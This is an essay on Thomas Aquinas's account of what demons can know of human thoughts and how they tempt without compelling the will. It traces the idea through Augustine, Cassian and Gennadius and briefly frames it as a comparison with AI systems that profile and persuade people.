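# Aquinas on what demons can know of human minds, and the comparison with persuasive AI

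## Demons, human faculties and hidden thoughts before Aquinas

Medieval Christian theologians asked whether demons, whose minds they considered far stronger than human ones, can read a person's thoughts, and what demons can do to him if they cannot. Thomas Aquinas (about 1225–1274), a Dominican friar and theologian, answered that a demon cannot see what someone is thinking. It can infer a good deal from his body and his past, and it can work on his imagination and passions, but it cannot force his will. This answer now comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence because an AI system that profiles and persuades people is in a roughly similar position. It has records of what they write, say and do but no direct view of what they think, and researchers are trying to measure how far it can influence them. The comparison does not require belief in demons, since Aquinas's demon can serve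 as a limiting case, an observer with every natural advantage except access to the thought itself.

### Seeing bread, wanting it, taking it

The doctrine depends on an account of the human person that the scholastics, the theologians of the medieval universities, took largely from Aristotle. They divided the mind into powers and classified each by whether it works through a bodily organ.

Suppose a hungry man passes a baker's stall and perceives a loaf's colour and smell through his senses. After he turns the corner, he can still picture the loaf. The power that stores and presents such pictures is the imagination, and the scholastics called the picture a phantasm. For Aquinas, imagination is a bodily power that needs an organ, as sight needs the eye, which is why fever or drink can disturb it.

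The man also knows what bread is, and no picture can give him that. A picture of a loaf has some particular shape and colour, while the notion of bread applies to a roll, a flatbread and a loaf that nobody has baked yet. Aquinas puts the contrast briefly in *The Punishment Of The Demons*, a question of his main work, the *Summa theologiae*: sense apprehends particular objects and the intellect considers universals. The intellect has no organ of its own, yet it draws its knowledge from phantasms. From the pictures of many loaves it abstracts a form by which it can think of bread as such, and the scholastic name for this form is an intelligible species. ("Species" here has nothing to do with biology.)

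A single act of thinking uses both the intelligible species and the phantasm. When the man thinks "that is bread, and it would do for supper", the intelligible species supplies what bread is and the phantasm supplies the image of the loaf on the stall. Aquinas holds that a human being in this life always needs the phantasm as well as the intelligible species, even to think about something nobody can picture properly.

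A person can have a species without using it. The man knows what bread is even while he sleeps or worries about his rent, but he thinks of bread only when he uses that knowledge. Aquinas holds that a man does this at will, in *Whether angels know secret thoughts?*, an article of the *Summa* that the online library CCEL prints in English. A secret thought here means what someone is actually considering or willing at the moment, not what he knows in general or tends to think.

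Appetite divides in the same way, into the sensitive appetite and the will. The smell of the loaf makes the man's mouth water and his stomach tighten, and he desires it. This desire belongs to the sensitive appetite, a bodily power that seeks the particular good which sense or imagination presents. Its movements are the passions, such as desire, fear and anger, and each brings some bodily change. The will seeks the good as reason understands it, so the man can weigh the loaf against other goods, considering that it belongs to the baker, that today is a fast day, and that there are hungry children at home. He decides through his will whether to take the bread. Aquinas says that human reason passes from one consideration to another and can end at either of two opposites, so a man can decide to take the loaf and then change his mind.

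The powers act on one another in both directions. Hunger pushes the man towards the stall, and sometimes he follows it. But he can also call up the picture of the loaf on purpose, or drive it out by thinking of something else. Aquinas borrows Aristotle's remark in the *Ethics* that the lower part of the soul has some share in reason, because it can obey it. So two men with the same watering mouth and the same picture in their heads may be doing different things, one planning a theft and the other offering up his hunger as a penance. An observer who could see their bodies and even their imaginations would still have to find out which man was doing which.

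### What a demon is

For Aquinas, an angel is an intellect without a body. It has no senses, imagination or sensitive appetite, so it forms no phantasms and feels no passions in the strict sense. It has joy, fear and sorrow only as simple acts of will. It thinks through intelligible species that it has from the beginning, whereas humans must acquire theirs through the senses. A demon is an angel that has turned to evil. Its will does not turn back from that choice, but it keeps all its natural powers. *The Punishment Of The Demons* gives the reason: an angel is a simple substance, so God cannot punish it by removing a part, as a man might lose a hand or a foot. The demon loses the knowledge that produces love of God and keeps only some of what grace reveals, but its natural knowledge is undiminished. It also learns from long experience in a sense, because when an event matches a species it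 already has, it knows as present what it had not known would happen.

### Scripture and Augustine

Two biblical verses set early limits on who can know the human heart. In Jeremiah 17:9–10 the prophet calls the heart perverse and unsearchable and asks who can know it, and God replies that he searches it. In 1 Corinthians 2:11 Paul asks who knows the things of a man except the spirit of the man that is in him. Jeremiah reserves this knowledge to God, while Paul also allows it to the man himself. Neither verse mentions demons, but it is easy to infer that they are excluded, and Aquinas relies on both verses when he draws that inference.

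Some lay Christians asked Augustine, bishop of Hippo in North Africa, how a pagan prophecy could have foretold the fall of the temple of Serapis in Alexandria, which happened in 391 or 392. He explains it in *On the Divination of Demons*, a tract of about 406 to 410 that was newly translated into English in 2020. Demons, he says, have bodies made of air, which perceive more keenly than ours and move faster than birds, and they live so long that they have seen far more than any human being. But a hound is no wiser for smelling what its master cannot, and a corrupt old doctor may predict the course of an illness without being a better man than his patient. In the same way, demons' abilities do not make them worth worshipping.

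Augustine then explains how demons predict particular events. Often they announce what they are about to do themselves. They foresee storms from the state of the air, as a doctor foresees illness from the state of a body. Sometimes, he says, they learn people's dispositions "with complete ease", including those conceived only in thought, when the mind expresses certain signs in the body.

Augustine argues for this last claim from visible emotion. A violent emotion shows on the face, where anyone can read it, so he thinks it should not seem incredible that calmer thoughts also leave signs, too faint for human senses but plain enough to a demon's. Anyone can tell that the man at the stall is staring at the bread. If Augustine is right, the man's quiet decision to come back after dark also marks his body. Augustine has no evidence that it does, and he asks readers only not to rule it out.

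*'You have been in Afghanistan, I perceive'* (O'Neill, 2011), a study of Augustine's demonology, takes its title from Sherlock Holmes's first words to Watson. Holmes has inferred this from Watson's tanned face, pale wrists and stiff arm, and Watson thinks it uncanny until he hears the steps. On O'Neill's reading, the knowledge of Augustine's demons exceeds ours in degree, not in kind. The comparison fits the text well, even in its implication that demons can misread signs, since Augustine says they are very often wrong. O'Neill also insists, against the historian G. R. Evans, that these demons are physical creatures. That matters for what follows because the whole explanation of their knowledge depends on the sharper senses of an airy body.

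In the tract, demons persuade as well as predict, though later writers treated the two themes separately. Augustine thinks they enter human bodies unperceived and mix themselves into people's thoughts through imagined sights, whether people are asleep or awake. He adds that they persuade people whose habits make the demons certain they will consent. He thus already connects knowledge of a person with influence over him. According to the chapter *Demonic Phenomena*, however, Augustine's demons have power over bodies and appearances but none over understanding and will.

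Near the end of his life, Augustine reviewed and corrected his own books in the *Retractations*. He quoted his sentence about bodily signs and said that he had written with more assurance than he should have on a very obscure question. In the French version of the chapter, BKV's *De la divination des démons*, he still holds that demons come to know people's thoughts, and says that experience has established it, but he no longer claims to know how. The bodies of people who are thinking may give off signs that demons perceive and we do not, or demons may know by some other, spiritual power. He says that human beings can discover which only with great difficulty or not at all.

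Aquinas, quoting this passage, shortens it to "it cannot be asserted how this is done". That is a fair summary, but it leaves out how much Augustine had left open. If demons learn thoughts from bodily signs, they cannot learn a thought that leaves no sign. If they have a spiritual power of knowing thoughts, nothing in the correction limits that power, and Jeremiah's verse becomes hard to maintain. Anyone who wanted to keep both Augustine and Jeremiah had to explain why demons cannot know thoughts by a spiritual power.

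### Cassian, Gennadius and the schools

John Cassian, a monk who had lived among the hermits of Egypt before settling in Marseilles, had offered such a reason in the early fifth century. In his *Conference 7*, an old hermit named Serenus answers the questions of a visitor, Germanus, who worries that demons are so closely joined to the soul that a man can hardly tell their promptings from his own will. Serenus concedes that one spirit can come close to another and persuade it unseen, but he says it cannot enter the other. He holds that only God can enter a soul and see its recesses, because only God is truly incorporeal; angels, demons and human souls all have bodies of some kind, however fine.

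Germanus objects that demons must be able to see our thoughts if they plant them, as John's Gospel says the devil did when he put it into Judas's heart to betray Jesus. Serenus replies that a demon that plants a suggestion must still watch the man to learn whether he has accepted it. When demons have suggested gluttony and then notice a monk looking anxiously at the window or the sun, or asking eagerly what time it is, they conclude that he has become greedy for food. They recognise anger from a change of colour or panting, and grief from a silent groan. Serenus adds that clever men can read such signs in one another, so subtler beings will read them better.

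He next compares demons to thieves in a dark house, who scatter grains of sand about the room and listen to the sound each object makes to find out where the valuables are and what metal they are made of. In the same way, demons scatter suggestions over a man and watch which ones his body responds to. By repeating this test, Cassian's demons learn the fault to which a particular man is most prone. A demon might tempt the hungry man with bread, then perhaps with money, and note when he slowed his step. This goes beyond Augustine's account of signs, in which demons only observe. Serenus passes over an obvious weakness in the method, which is that a monk may look at the sun because he is waiting for the hour of prayer, not because he is hungry.

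Cassian also says that demons incite people to sin but do not compel them. If they could force sins as easily as they suggest them, nobody could avoid any sin the demons chose. Serenus thinks that even in possession the demon does not merge with the soul. It clouds the intellect by weighing down the parts of the body on which the soul's activity depends, much as wine or fever does.

A generation or two later, the same position appears in the *Book of Church Dogmas*, a brief handbook of doctrine usually credited to Gennadius, a priest of Marseilles who died in 496. It says that the devil does not see the soul's inner thoughts but gathers them from the movements of the body. Like Cassian, its author holds that only God is incorporeal and that angels and demons have bodies without flesh. Turner (1906), in *The Liber Ecclesiasticorum Dogmatum*, concluded that someone in Gaul wrote the original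 after 450 and that the version under Gennadius's name is a revision, unless the original was an early anonymous work by Gennadius himself. Turner also printed a letter from F. W. Puller, who noted that the book's defence of free will suits Marseilles, where Cassian's influence was strong. Cassian is therefore a likely source for the chapter on thoughts, though the evidence is circumstantial.

The handbook circulated widely. Scribes copied it under Gennadius's name, under Augustine's, as a document of the council of Nicaea, and anonymously. The catalogue entry for the Bodleian Libraries' *Liber ecclesiasticorum dogmatum* lists nine manuscripts in Oxford alone. The oldest is from western Germany at the end of the ninth century, and others come from Buildwas in England in 1167 and from fourteenth-century Oxford. A short list of approved doctrines was convenient for teachers, and one attributed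 to Augustine would have had more authority than a monk's dialogue. By the 1480s, writers could use the claim as a premise. One argument in *Question VII* of the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for prosecuting witches that Standard Ebooks publishes in English, is that to turn minds to love or hatred the devil would have to see the heart's inner thoughts, which contradicts authority.

In the article on secret thoughts, Aquinas names Jeremiah, Paul, Augustine and Pope Gregory the Great as authorities. He does not cite Cassian or Gennadius. One objection relies on Gregory's statement that in the resurrection each person's mind will be as evident to others as to himself. The Gospel says the risen will be like angels, so it would seem that angels can already see into a conscience.

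Aquinas could not adopt the older explanations unchanged. Augustine held that demons read faces with the senses of their airy bodies, but Aquinas's demons have no senses. Cassian argued that demons cannot enter the soul because only God is incorporeal, but Aquinas held that angels and demons are incorporeal too. He therefore needed another reason why thoughts are private, and he looked for it in the will.

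## What demons can know of a human mind, according to Aquinas

Aquinas discussed the privacy of thought at least three times: in the late 1250s in *The Knowledge of Angels*, part of his disputed questions *On Truth*; in the 1260s in the *Summa* article on secret thoughts; and around 1270 in *On Evil*, whose last question concerns demons. (A disputed question is a written academic debate that presents the objections, then the master's answer, then his reply to each objection.) He reaches nearly the same conclusion each time, but his reason for it changes. He often writes about angels, but the limits he finds also apply to demons, because a demon keeps the natural powers of an angel and gains no new ones.

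### Knowing a thought by its effects

In the CCEL text of the *Summa* article, Aquinas says that one can know a secret thought either in its effect or as it is in the mind. Suppose a woman opens a letter and goes pale. Her brother sees this and concludes that she has read bad news, so he knows her thought in its effect. To know it as it is in her mind, he would have to grasp the thought directly, without inferring it from anything else. Aquinas says that only God, apart from the woman herself, can know it this way.

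The distinction allows Aquinas to accept two authorities that seem to conflict. He takes Augustine to mean thoughts in their effects when Augustine writes that demons learn what people are thinking from signs in the body. He takes God's words to Jeremiah, that he searches the heart, to mean thoughts as they are in the mind. In *On Evil* Aquinas quotes Augustine's later correction at length, this time including the possibility of a spiritual power, which he treats as a question that Augustine left for others to settle. He now cites the *Book of Church Dogmas*, which he had not used in the *Summa* article, among the authorities against such a power.

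### What a demon sees in the soul

In *On Evil*, Aquinas grants that a demon can see the intelligible species, or forms, in a human soul, but not how the person uses them. He says that a form and its use are identical only in God. Higher intellects think through more universal forms, and he argues that they can therefore fully grasp the forms of lower intellects, while lower intellects cannot fully grasp theirs. Angels rank above human beings, so both good and bad angels can know the forms in a human soul. They can also know the soul's habits, meaning the settled qualities it has acquired, better than they know its thoughts.

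So Aquinas's demon can see much of what a person's mind contains, but not what she is doing with it. It can see that a woman knows geometry, for example, but not whether she is doing any. Cassian's demons have less access, and he compares them to thieves who have to scatter sand in a dark house to find out what is there.

Modern scholars connect this use of a species with attention. Cory (2015) does so in *Attention, intentionality, and mind-reading in Aquinas's De malo, q. 16, a. 8*, a chapter on this article of *On Evil*, and Reichberg (2024), in *Toward a Thomistic Theory of Attention*, gives a systematic account of attention across Aquinas's writings. On Reichberg's account, attention belongs to minds that cannot take in everything at once, whether animal, human or angelic. It is a limited resource that such a mind uses up in putting some items ahead of others, and it results in the precise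 angle from which the mind considers an item. Two people who know what a triangle is may attend to different things, one to the sum of its angles and the other to a triangular field he hopes to buy. A demon that sees the species of triangle in both minds does not yet know which person is thinking about the angles and which about the field.

### The argument from the will

Aquinas bases his case for the privacy of thought on the will, because the will puts a species to use. His argument in the *Summa* has four steps.

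1. A person who has an intelligible species uses it at will. Whether he actually considers something therefore depends entirely on his will.
2. Only God can work within the will, because a rational creature is subject to God alone, who is its principal object and its last end.
3. God alone therefore knows what is in another's will and what depends only on that will.
4. God alone therefore knows what another person is actually thinking.

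Aquinas takes the exception for the person himself from Paul's verse.

For the first step, Aquinas relies mostly on the ordinary experience of turning one's mind to something. In *On Evil* he also cites Averroes, the twelfth-century Muslim commentator on Aristotle, who described a habit as what someone uses when he wills. This step is most plausible for deliberate thinking. It is less obviously true of unbidden thoughts, such as a worry about debt that wakes someone at night, and Aquinas needs the word "entirely" for the rest of his argument to cover every thought.

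The second step is a thesis about God that Aquinas defends elsewhere in the *Summa* and more briefly in *On Evil*. In the shorter version, he argues that the object of the will is good in general, not any particular good, and that good in general is rooted in the highest good, which is God. An angel is only one good among others, so it cannot move the will from within.

The move from the second step to the third needs the most support. An astronomer can know where the moon is without being able to move it, so a demon that cannot move the will might still know it. In the *Summa* article, Aquinas links the two steps only with the word "consequently". He gives fuller reasons in the other two works, and those reasons differ.

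### Why a demon that cannot move the will cannot see it

In *The Knowledge of Angels*, Aquinas argues that angels naturally know things through forms God has given them, and that these forms are all likenesses of things that exist in nature. An angel knows a stone, for example, through a form that resembles stones. But Aquinas says the motion of the will does not depend on any natural cause or have any connection with one, so no likeness of natural things can represent it. An angel can therefore learn of it only if God reveals it.

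An angel knows the moon because the moon belongs to nature and the angel has a form that matches it. Whether the angel can also move the moon does not matter. An objector in *On Evil* uses the same principle to argue against Aquinas that if knowledge comes about through likeness, and wicked thoughts make a man like a demon, then demons ought to know at least the wicked thoughts. Aquinas replies that knowledge requires a likeness that represents its object, which natural resemblance does not supply. A man knows a stone because his soul contains the form of stone, not an actual stone.

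The argument in *The Knowledge of Angels* depends on the claim that the will's motion has no natural cause. A reader who thinks choices have natural causes, in the brain for instance, will reject the argument because of this claim. If the reader is right, a choice is a natural event, and the rest of the argument gives no reason why an angel could not know it as it knows an eclipse.

In *On Evil*, Aquinas argues that when a higher cause moves someone, only that cause and the one it moves can know what it has arranged. For example, a citizen is subject to an official and, above the official, to the king. If the king gives the citizen an order directly, the official cannot know it. Aquinas thinks the human will is directly under God in the same way, with no angel between them, so only God and the person willing, and no demon, can know what the will is doing.

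This analogy is weaker than it first appears. The official has no right to see the order and no routine way of learning about it, but he might read the letter over the citizen's shoulder. The comparison shows only that he does not learn the contents through his office, not that he could never find them out.

Aquinas comes closer to meeting this difficulty in his reply to another objector, who asks how the will could hide a thought from a demon. The objector argues that the will can't do so by removing the thought, since there would then be no thought, or by moving it far away, since distance is no obstacle to an angel. Nor can it put something in front of the thought, since demons can see everything else in the soul and would see past it. Aquinas agrees that the will does none of these things, but says that thoughts are hidden by the very fact that they come from the will. In terms of the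 king and the citizen, there is no letter to intercept, so a more intelligent demon would be no closer to seeing the thought.

Aquinas still uses part of the earlier argument in *On Evil*, where he says that angels know lower natures through forms that God implanted in them, and that this knowledge does not extend to voluntary thoughts. He had also already said in *The Knowledge of Angels* that only God can influence the will. But the later argument, the one from the king, depends more on theology because it requires a God who moves the will directly. Someone who does not believe in God could do little with it, though he could still ask whether choices fall outside nature, and so take a version of the earlier argument seriously.

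In the *Summa* article, Aquinas also discusses the will when he replies to an objection drawn from Gregory about the resurrection. He says two things now keep one man from knowing another's thought: the grossness of the body, and the will, which shuts up its secrets. The resurrection will remove the bodily obstacle, which angels do not have even now, but the will remains an obstacle for both risen humans and angels. Aquinas adds that the risen body's brightness will show how much grace and glory a soul has, and that in this sense one person will be able to see another's mind.

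For Aquinas, thoughts are private because they are voluntary, whether or not the thinker has a body, so one angel cannot read another's thoughts any more than a demon can read a human being's. Murillo (2023), in *On the possibility of mind-reading or the external control of behavior*, calls the will the keeper of interiority for Aquinas, and argues that if minds were fully transparent, the free decision to communicate would be superfluous. This account fits the *Summa* well, which describes the will as shutting up its secrets. It fits *On Evil* a little less well, where the will does not have to do anything to keep a thought private.

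### What the body gives away

A demon therefore cannot know a human mind directly and has to depend on its effects, which Aquinas describes as a series from the obvious to the hidden. Strong passions appear in the face, where even rather dim-witted people can read them, and he quotes Aristotle's remark that people turn pale with fear and blush with shame. A milder passion may leave the face unchanged but alter the heartbeat, which a skilled doctor can feel in the pulse. Other bodily changes are too hidden for any doctor to find, and Aquinas says that demons penetrate these more deeply than any human being. He puts no sharp break in the series, and the demon uses the same method as the doctor but can detect more of the signs.

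One objector in *On Evil* argues that demons cannot learn thoughts from bodily signs, because they have no senses. Blushes and heartbeats are perceived by sense, the objector says, and angels do not gather their knowledge from sensible things, so if demons know thoughts at all, they must know them directly. Aquinas answers that a demon can perceive the sensible effect without senses, through forms it already has, and then surmise from it something beyond its natural knowledge. His example is the inference that a certain man is God because he raises the dead.

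In CCEL's text of the *Summa* article, Aquinas accepts that a demon can know some of what goes on in the imagination and the sensitive appetite, since these too are bodily powers. An animal's appetite does not control its own act but follows whatever impression has reached it, so an angel, which knows bodies and their conditions, can know what is passing in a dog's appetite and imagination. It can know the same about a man insofar as his appetite is following a bodily impression, as when the smell of roasting meat makes him hungry. But a man can also picture roast meat on purpose, perhaps because he is planning a feast. Aquinas says that angels do not necessarily know the movements of imagination and appetite that are caused by will and reason.

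Aquinas does not explain how much he means to leave open by "necessarily". He may mean that the angel does not see the picture itself, or only that it does not know the man has called it up. His conclusion does not depend on the answer. In *The Knowledge of Angels*, an objector assumes that angels know the phantasms in our imagination, and Aquinas replies that knowing them would not be enough to know our thoughts.

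In *The Knowledge of Angels*, Aquinas also describes a kind of evidence that he does not use in his main answers in the other two works. A person can gain or lose merit by what he thinks, and an angel can know the resulting change in his condition, for better or worse. An objector had quoted the third-century theologian Origen on thoughts that leave marks on those who have them, and Aquinas identifies these marks with merits and demerits. But an angel could not tell from the mark alone whether a man had become worse by brooding on revenge or by planning a fraud.

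A demon therefore has a wide range of evidence, and can use it to produce results that look like mind-reading. An objector in *On Evil* takes an example from Augustine's *City of God*. A man was puzzling over a question, and a philosopher appeared to him in a dream and answered it. The objector supposes that a demon staged the dream, and infers that it must have read the answer in the philosopher's memory. Aquinas offers three other explanations. The demon may have known the answer itself, without knowing that the philosopher knew it. It may have learned from outward signs that the philosopher knew it. Or a good angel may have caused the appearance. Aquinas does not choose among these explanations, and any one of them is enough to defeat the inference.

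### Why signs give only general knowledge

Aquinas says in *The Knowledge of Angels* that bodily signs indicate thoughts only in a general way. Many different thoughts can make a person joyful or sorrowful in the same way. A man's heart may leap because his daughter has recovered from a fever, because his rival has gone bankrupt, or because he has understood a proof. A demon that knows his heart has leapt can tell that something has pleased him, but not which of these it was.

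An objector in *On Evil* argues that demons must know thoughts directly because bodily signs are ambiguous. A face may flush from anger or from shame. If demons had only such signs, he says, they could never know thoughts, yet everyone agrees that they know some. Aquinas concedes that the same sign, taken generally, can go with many effects, but he says that particular signs differ in ways that demons perceive better than humans do. A demon may therefore be able to tell an angry flush from an ashamed one when a human can't.

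This reply sets no limit on what finer perception could distinguish. If finer perception can separate anger from shame, it may also be able to separate one kind of joy from another. So Aquinas needs other reasons for thinking that some thoughts would escape even a perfect observer of the body, and he gives two in *The Knowledge of Angels*.

One reason is that neither a species nor a phantasm (a picture in the imagination) determines what someone is thinking. Anyone who has the species of man can think many different things about man, such as that he is mortal or that he is a social animal. Reason can also use the same phantasms to think about different objects. Someone can use the same picture of a neighbour to think that the neighbour owes money or that he looks ill. They can also use it to think that he does not owe money, because a picture of a man does not affirm or deny anything.

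Some of Aquinas's contemporaries seem to have preferred a compromise in which demons know thoughts that use phantasms, or mental images, but not pure contemplation. The objector who reports this view in *On Evil* points out that it would let demons know every human thought, because Aristotle teaches that the soul never thinks without a phantasm. Aquinas agrees with Aristotle, and adds that people know even God through images of his effects. Since no human thought lacks an image, he has to argue that a demon can see the image without seeing how the mind uses it.

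The other reason a demon cannot read every thought from the body is that some thinking does not affect the body. An objector in *The Knowledge of Angels* claims that every thought leaves a bodily trace. Aquinas replies that the bodily motion belonging to the passions follows only practical knowledge, which concerns what to do or avoid. Quoting Aristotle's *On the Soul*, he says that when we consider something speculatively, we are like people looking at things in pictures. A painted lion, for example, does not make anyone run. Similarly, a student can consider whether theft is always unjust without feeling tempted to steal, and a demon observing his pulse would learn nothing about the question he was considering.

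Aquinas must mean this in a limited sense. He also holds that speculative thinking uses phantasms and that phantasms are in a bodily organ, so even the student's thought involves something bodily. But it need not involve a passion, with the change in heartbeat that a passion brings. A demon that can observe the imagination as well as the heart would still have some evidence of the thought. For that case, Aquinas has to rely instead on the point that one phantasm can serve many thoughts.

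Aquinas also offers indirect evidence by quoting Augustine, who says that demons would not tempt a man if they could clearly see the inner thought that arises from his virtues. Demons do tempt virtuous people and fail, so presumably they cannot see this thought clearly. The inference is reasonable if a demon cares about succeeding, but weaker if it acts out of malice and might tempt a good man just to cause him discomfort.

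### A judge and a purse

Suppose a litigant leaves a purse of silver on a judge's table and goes out, and the judge sits looking at it. A demon watching him knows that his heart is beating faster and his skin has warmed. It knows that the image of the purse he has just seen is in his imagination. It sees the species by which he can think about money, gifts and justice, and the habit of legal learning he has built up over thirty years. It also remembers that he has kept such a purse twice before.

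The judge may be thinking that he will keep the gift, or that he will give it to the clerk in the morning. He may be thinking that he should never have taken the last one. Or he may be wondering, as he might have in law school, whether a gift counts as a bribe if it arrives after the verdict.

The signs help the demon narrow these down. A purely academic question would not make the man's heart race, so his pulse is evidence against it, though the sight of the silver alone might have had that effect. Shame about the last purse and desire for this one could both redden his face. A doctor might confuse the two, but the demon sees finer differences and may be able to tell that this is desire.

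The judge may still intend either to keep the purse or to hand it over, and the signs may be exactly the same in both cases. An honest man can want silver badly, and his pulse, his flush and the picture in his imagination may be the same as a corrupt man's. The two men differ in what their reason judges they ought to do and in whether their will consents, and Aquinas holds that reason and will can use the same desire and the same image in various ways. If the judge locks the purse in a chest, the demon learns a little more, but people also lock up things they intend to return.

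In *On Evil*, Aquinas distinguishes between knowing what the soul is and knowing that it exists. Demons perceive the soul's nature directly, while human beings have to work it out from what the soul does, so the demon understands better than the judge what human thinking is and how it works. But the judge knows that he is thinking, and what about, because he experiences himself doing it. He needs no philosophy to know what he is thinking about, which is what the demon is trying to discover.

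### Predicting what someone will do

The demon may also want to know what the judge will do tomorrow. Aquinas discusses foreknowledge in *On Evil* immediately before he turns to thoughts, and he distinguishes knowing a future event in itself from knowing it in its causes. Only God knows future events in themselves, because he sees the whole of time as present. Aquinas compares him to someone on a height who sees everyone on the road below at once, while a traveller on the road sees only those ahead of him. Angels and demons are like the traveller, and can know the future only through its causes. Aquinas says that this is strictly knowledge of the present, since they know how a cause is now inclined to act.

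How well demons can predict an event depends on its cause. Some causes produce their effects necessarily, so even human beings can predict those effects with certainty, as they do tomorrow's sunrise. Other causes usually produce their effects but can be obstructed, so their effects can be predicted only with probability. Angels and demons predict both kinds of effect better than people do because they know the powers of natural causes more thoroughly. In *The Knowledge of Angels*, Aquinas adds that angels, who consider all the causes, know as necessary some events that seem contingent to human beings, who consider only a few.

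A free choice has a different kind of cause, one that can go either way. From that cause alone, one can predict only that the judge will either keep the purse or not. But Aquinas says in *The Knowledge of Angels* that one can also consider what inclines a person in one direction, chiefly his habits and temperament, and so conjecture what he will freely do. Since the judge has kept two purses and is fond of comfort, both a demon and the judge's clerk would expect him to keep this one.

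Aquinas explains the demon's advantage over the clerk in response to an objection drawn from Isidore, the seventh-century bishop of Seville. Isidore had written that demons owe their keenness to the fineness of their nature, their long experience, and what good spirits reveal to them. The objector argues that all three can extend to the future. Aquinas replies that revelations go beyond a demon's natural power, so they depend on what good spirits choose to tell it. The fineness of its nature lets it foresee effects in their natural causes, such as the weather. It cannot foresee free human acts this way, but Aquinas says that demons know many things about them by experience.

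Aquinas concludes that even experience on this scale gives demons only probable knowledge of future events, never certainty, and he does not estimate how probable it is. An objector quotes Ecclesiastes, that there is nothing new under the sun, and argues that demons have lived so long that they must have seen something like every possible event. Aquinas replies that future events resemble past ones, but not in every respect, and that one future event may resemble different past events in different respects. This judge may be like one the demon watched in Carthage, who was equally greedy and kept the money, and also like one in Ravenna, who was equally afraid of scandal and sent it back. More centuries of observation would give the demon more judges to compare, but none would match this one in every respect. Statisticians face a similar difficulty when they decide which past cases to count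 as similar.

He also considers a determinist who thinks that a full enough list of causes would remove the uncertainty. The determinist's example is a man who eats salty food, becomes thirsty, and leaves his house at night to get a drink, and someone outside kills him. If every event has a cause and every cause brings about its effect, then the man's death was fixed when he ate. Aquinas rejects both assumptions. Something can stop a cause that would have been sufficient by itself, as water stops a fire from burning wood. And some events are coincidences that have no cause of their own. For example, a man has a reason to dig a grave in a certain place, and someone else had a reason to bury treasure there, but nothing causes the two to coincide.

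Thirst differs from fire in another way. Aquinas says that outside things can stir up passions, which in turn arouse reason and the will, but that reason and the will keep the power to act on those passions or not. A demon that knew about the salt, the thirst and the murderer in the street would have good grounds for a prediction but could still be wrong, because the thirsty man can stay at home.

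A demon may not need to be right every time. Aquinas remarks in *The Knowledge of Angels* that guardian angels can look after people without foreknowing what will happen to them, because they need only foresee what might happen and take suitable steps. The same reasoning applies to a demon that wishes someone harm. If it thinks the judge will probably keep the purse, it has enough reason to spend the evening working on him.

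Not all of a demon's correct predictions come from knowing people well. Aquinas says in *On Evil* that demons foretell the truth when good spirits have revealed it to them, when they know the causes, and when they announce what they are about to do themselves, as Augustine had noted. They foretell falsehoods when they want to deceive and when they are mistaken, either because God prevents them from carrying out their plans or because he acts outside the ordinary course of nature. If a demon foretells that two brothers will quarrel and then provokes them into it, the demon can be right without knowing what either brother was thinking.

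## How demons tempt and why they cannot compel, according to Aquinas

A demon that expects a judge to keep a litigant's purse can try to make him more likely to keep it. In the *Summa Theologica*, Aquinas devotes a question to the devil as a cause of sin, in which he explains what a tempter can and cannot do. He mostly writes of "the devil" in the singular, but the account applies to any demon.

### What can move the will

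Aquinas argues that a sin is an action, so whatever directly causes a sin must move the power that produces the action. Every sin is voluntary, so that power is the will. Only the will itself or God can move the will from within. Aquinas has already ruled out God as a cause of sin, which leaves the person's own will as the only direct cause.

The will also responds to its object, the good that a person has in view, and outsiders can have some influence on the will through that object. Suppose a litigant leaves silver on a judge's table. The silver attracts the judge, and the litigant has offered it to him. If the clerk then says that every judge in the province accepts such gifts, he is persuading the judge that it would be good to keep the silver. A demon can offer things, as the litigant does, or persuade, as the clerk does, but neither requires a power that human tempters lack.

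Neither the silver nor the litigant nor the clerk is enough to make the judge sin. Aquinas says that the only object that necessarily moves the will is its last end, which he takes to be complete happiness. Any lesser good leaves something out, so a person can find some respect in which it is not worth having. The silver would pay to mend the judge's roof, but taking it would also put him in the litigant's power. Aquinas concludes that the devil is neither a direct nor a sufficient cause of sin.

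Several authorities Aquinas cites seem to give the devil more power than this. Augustine writes that the devil inspires its friends with evil desires, and Isidore that it fills people's hearts with secret lusts. Aquinas takes both to mean that the devil suggests things to people or puts attractive objects in their way. Jerome called the devil the perfecter of evil, as God is the perfecter of good. Aquinas accepts the parallel only in part, because God causes good in people by moving the will inwardly and the devil cannot do that.

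This argument shows that there is always a reason against keeping the purse, but not that the judge will think of it while he is looking at the silver. A tempter who could keep that reason out of his mind would have much less need to overpower his will. Most of what Aquinas says about temptation from within concerns how a demon might keep such reasons out of a person's mind.

### Images and passions

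In an earlier question, *Of The Causes Of Sin, In General*, Aquinas calls reason and will the proximate internal cause of a human act, and sense perception and the sensitive appetite its remote cause. He argues that a demon can act on the remote cause from inside a person's body, because otherwise it could tempt people only by appearing to them visibly, which he considers plainly false. This argument will convince only readers who already think that demons cause some ordinary temptations.

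A demon wants to darken a person's reason so that he consents to sin. It therefore does not influence the intellect directly, since the only direct way is to enlighten it with truth. Aquinas says the darkening of reason comes from the imagination and the sensitive appetite, so he limits the demon's work inside a person to those two powers.

Aquinas bases his explanation on the premise that a spirit can move bodies from place to place. Unless God prevents it, a demon can bring about anything that results from moving matter, but it cannot turn matter into whatever it likes by commanding it.

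Aquinas uses Aristotle's theory of dreams to explain how demons can produce mental images by moving matter. On this theory, sense impressions remain in the body's "spirits", a fine substance that medieval physicians thought carried life and sensation. When an animal falls asleep, its blood sinks towards the central organ of sense and carries the impressions with it, so the animal seems to perceive things that are not there. In the part of *The Summa Theologica* on angels, Aquinas says this can also happen to people who are awake, as it does in madness, if there is a severe enough disturbance of their spirits and humours (the four fluids of ancient medicine). People can also call up past sights on purpose. Aquinas thinks an angel, good or bad, can produce the same result by moving the spirits and humours.

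The demon has to work with images that the senses have already supplied, so it cannot make a man born blind imagine colour. It could make the judge picture again the last purse he kept and the wine he bought with it. Aquinas says that nobody can imagine what he has never perceived "either wholly or partly", which seems to allow new combinations of old material, such as a purse larger than any the judge has seen.

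A demon can rouse a passion by similar means, because each passion goes with a particular movement of the heart and the spirits, and the demon can help produce that movement. One objector says this is impossible, since the inner acts of a living thing must come from a principle within it. Aquinas replies that outside heat helps the body digest food, although the body still does the digesting. In the same way, the judge's greed is his own even if a demon helped stir it up.

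The passion then makes the image more effective. Someone in a passion notices faint images he would otherwise miss, and Aquinas quotes Aristotle's remark that even a slight likeness can remind a lover of his beloved. A judge whose greed a demon has already stirred might hear the clerk's keys and think of coins. While a passion lasts, whatever it inclines someone to do seems good to him, so when the judge pictures himself keeping the purse, doing so seems sensible.

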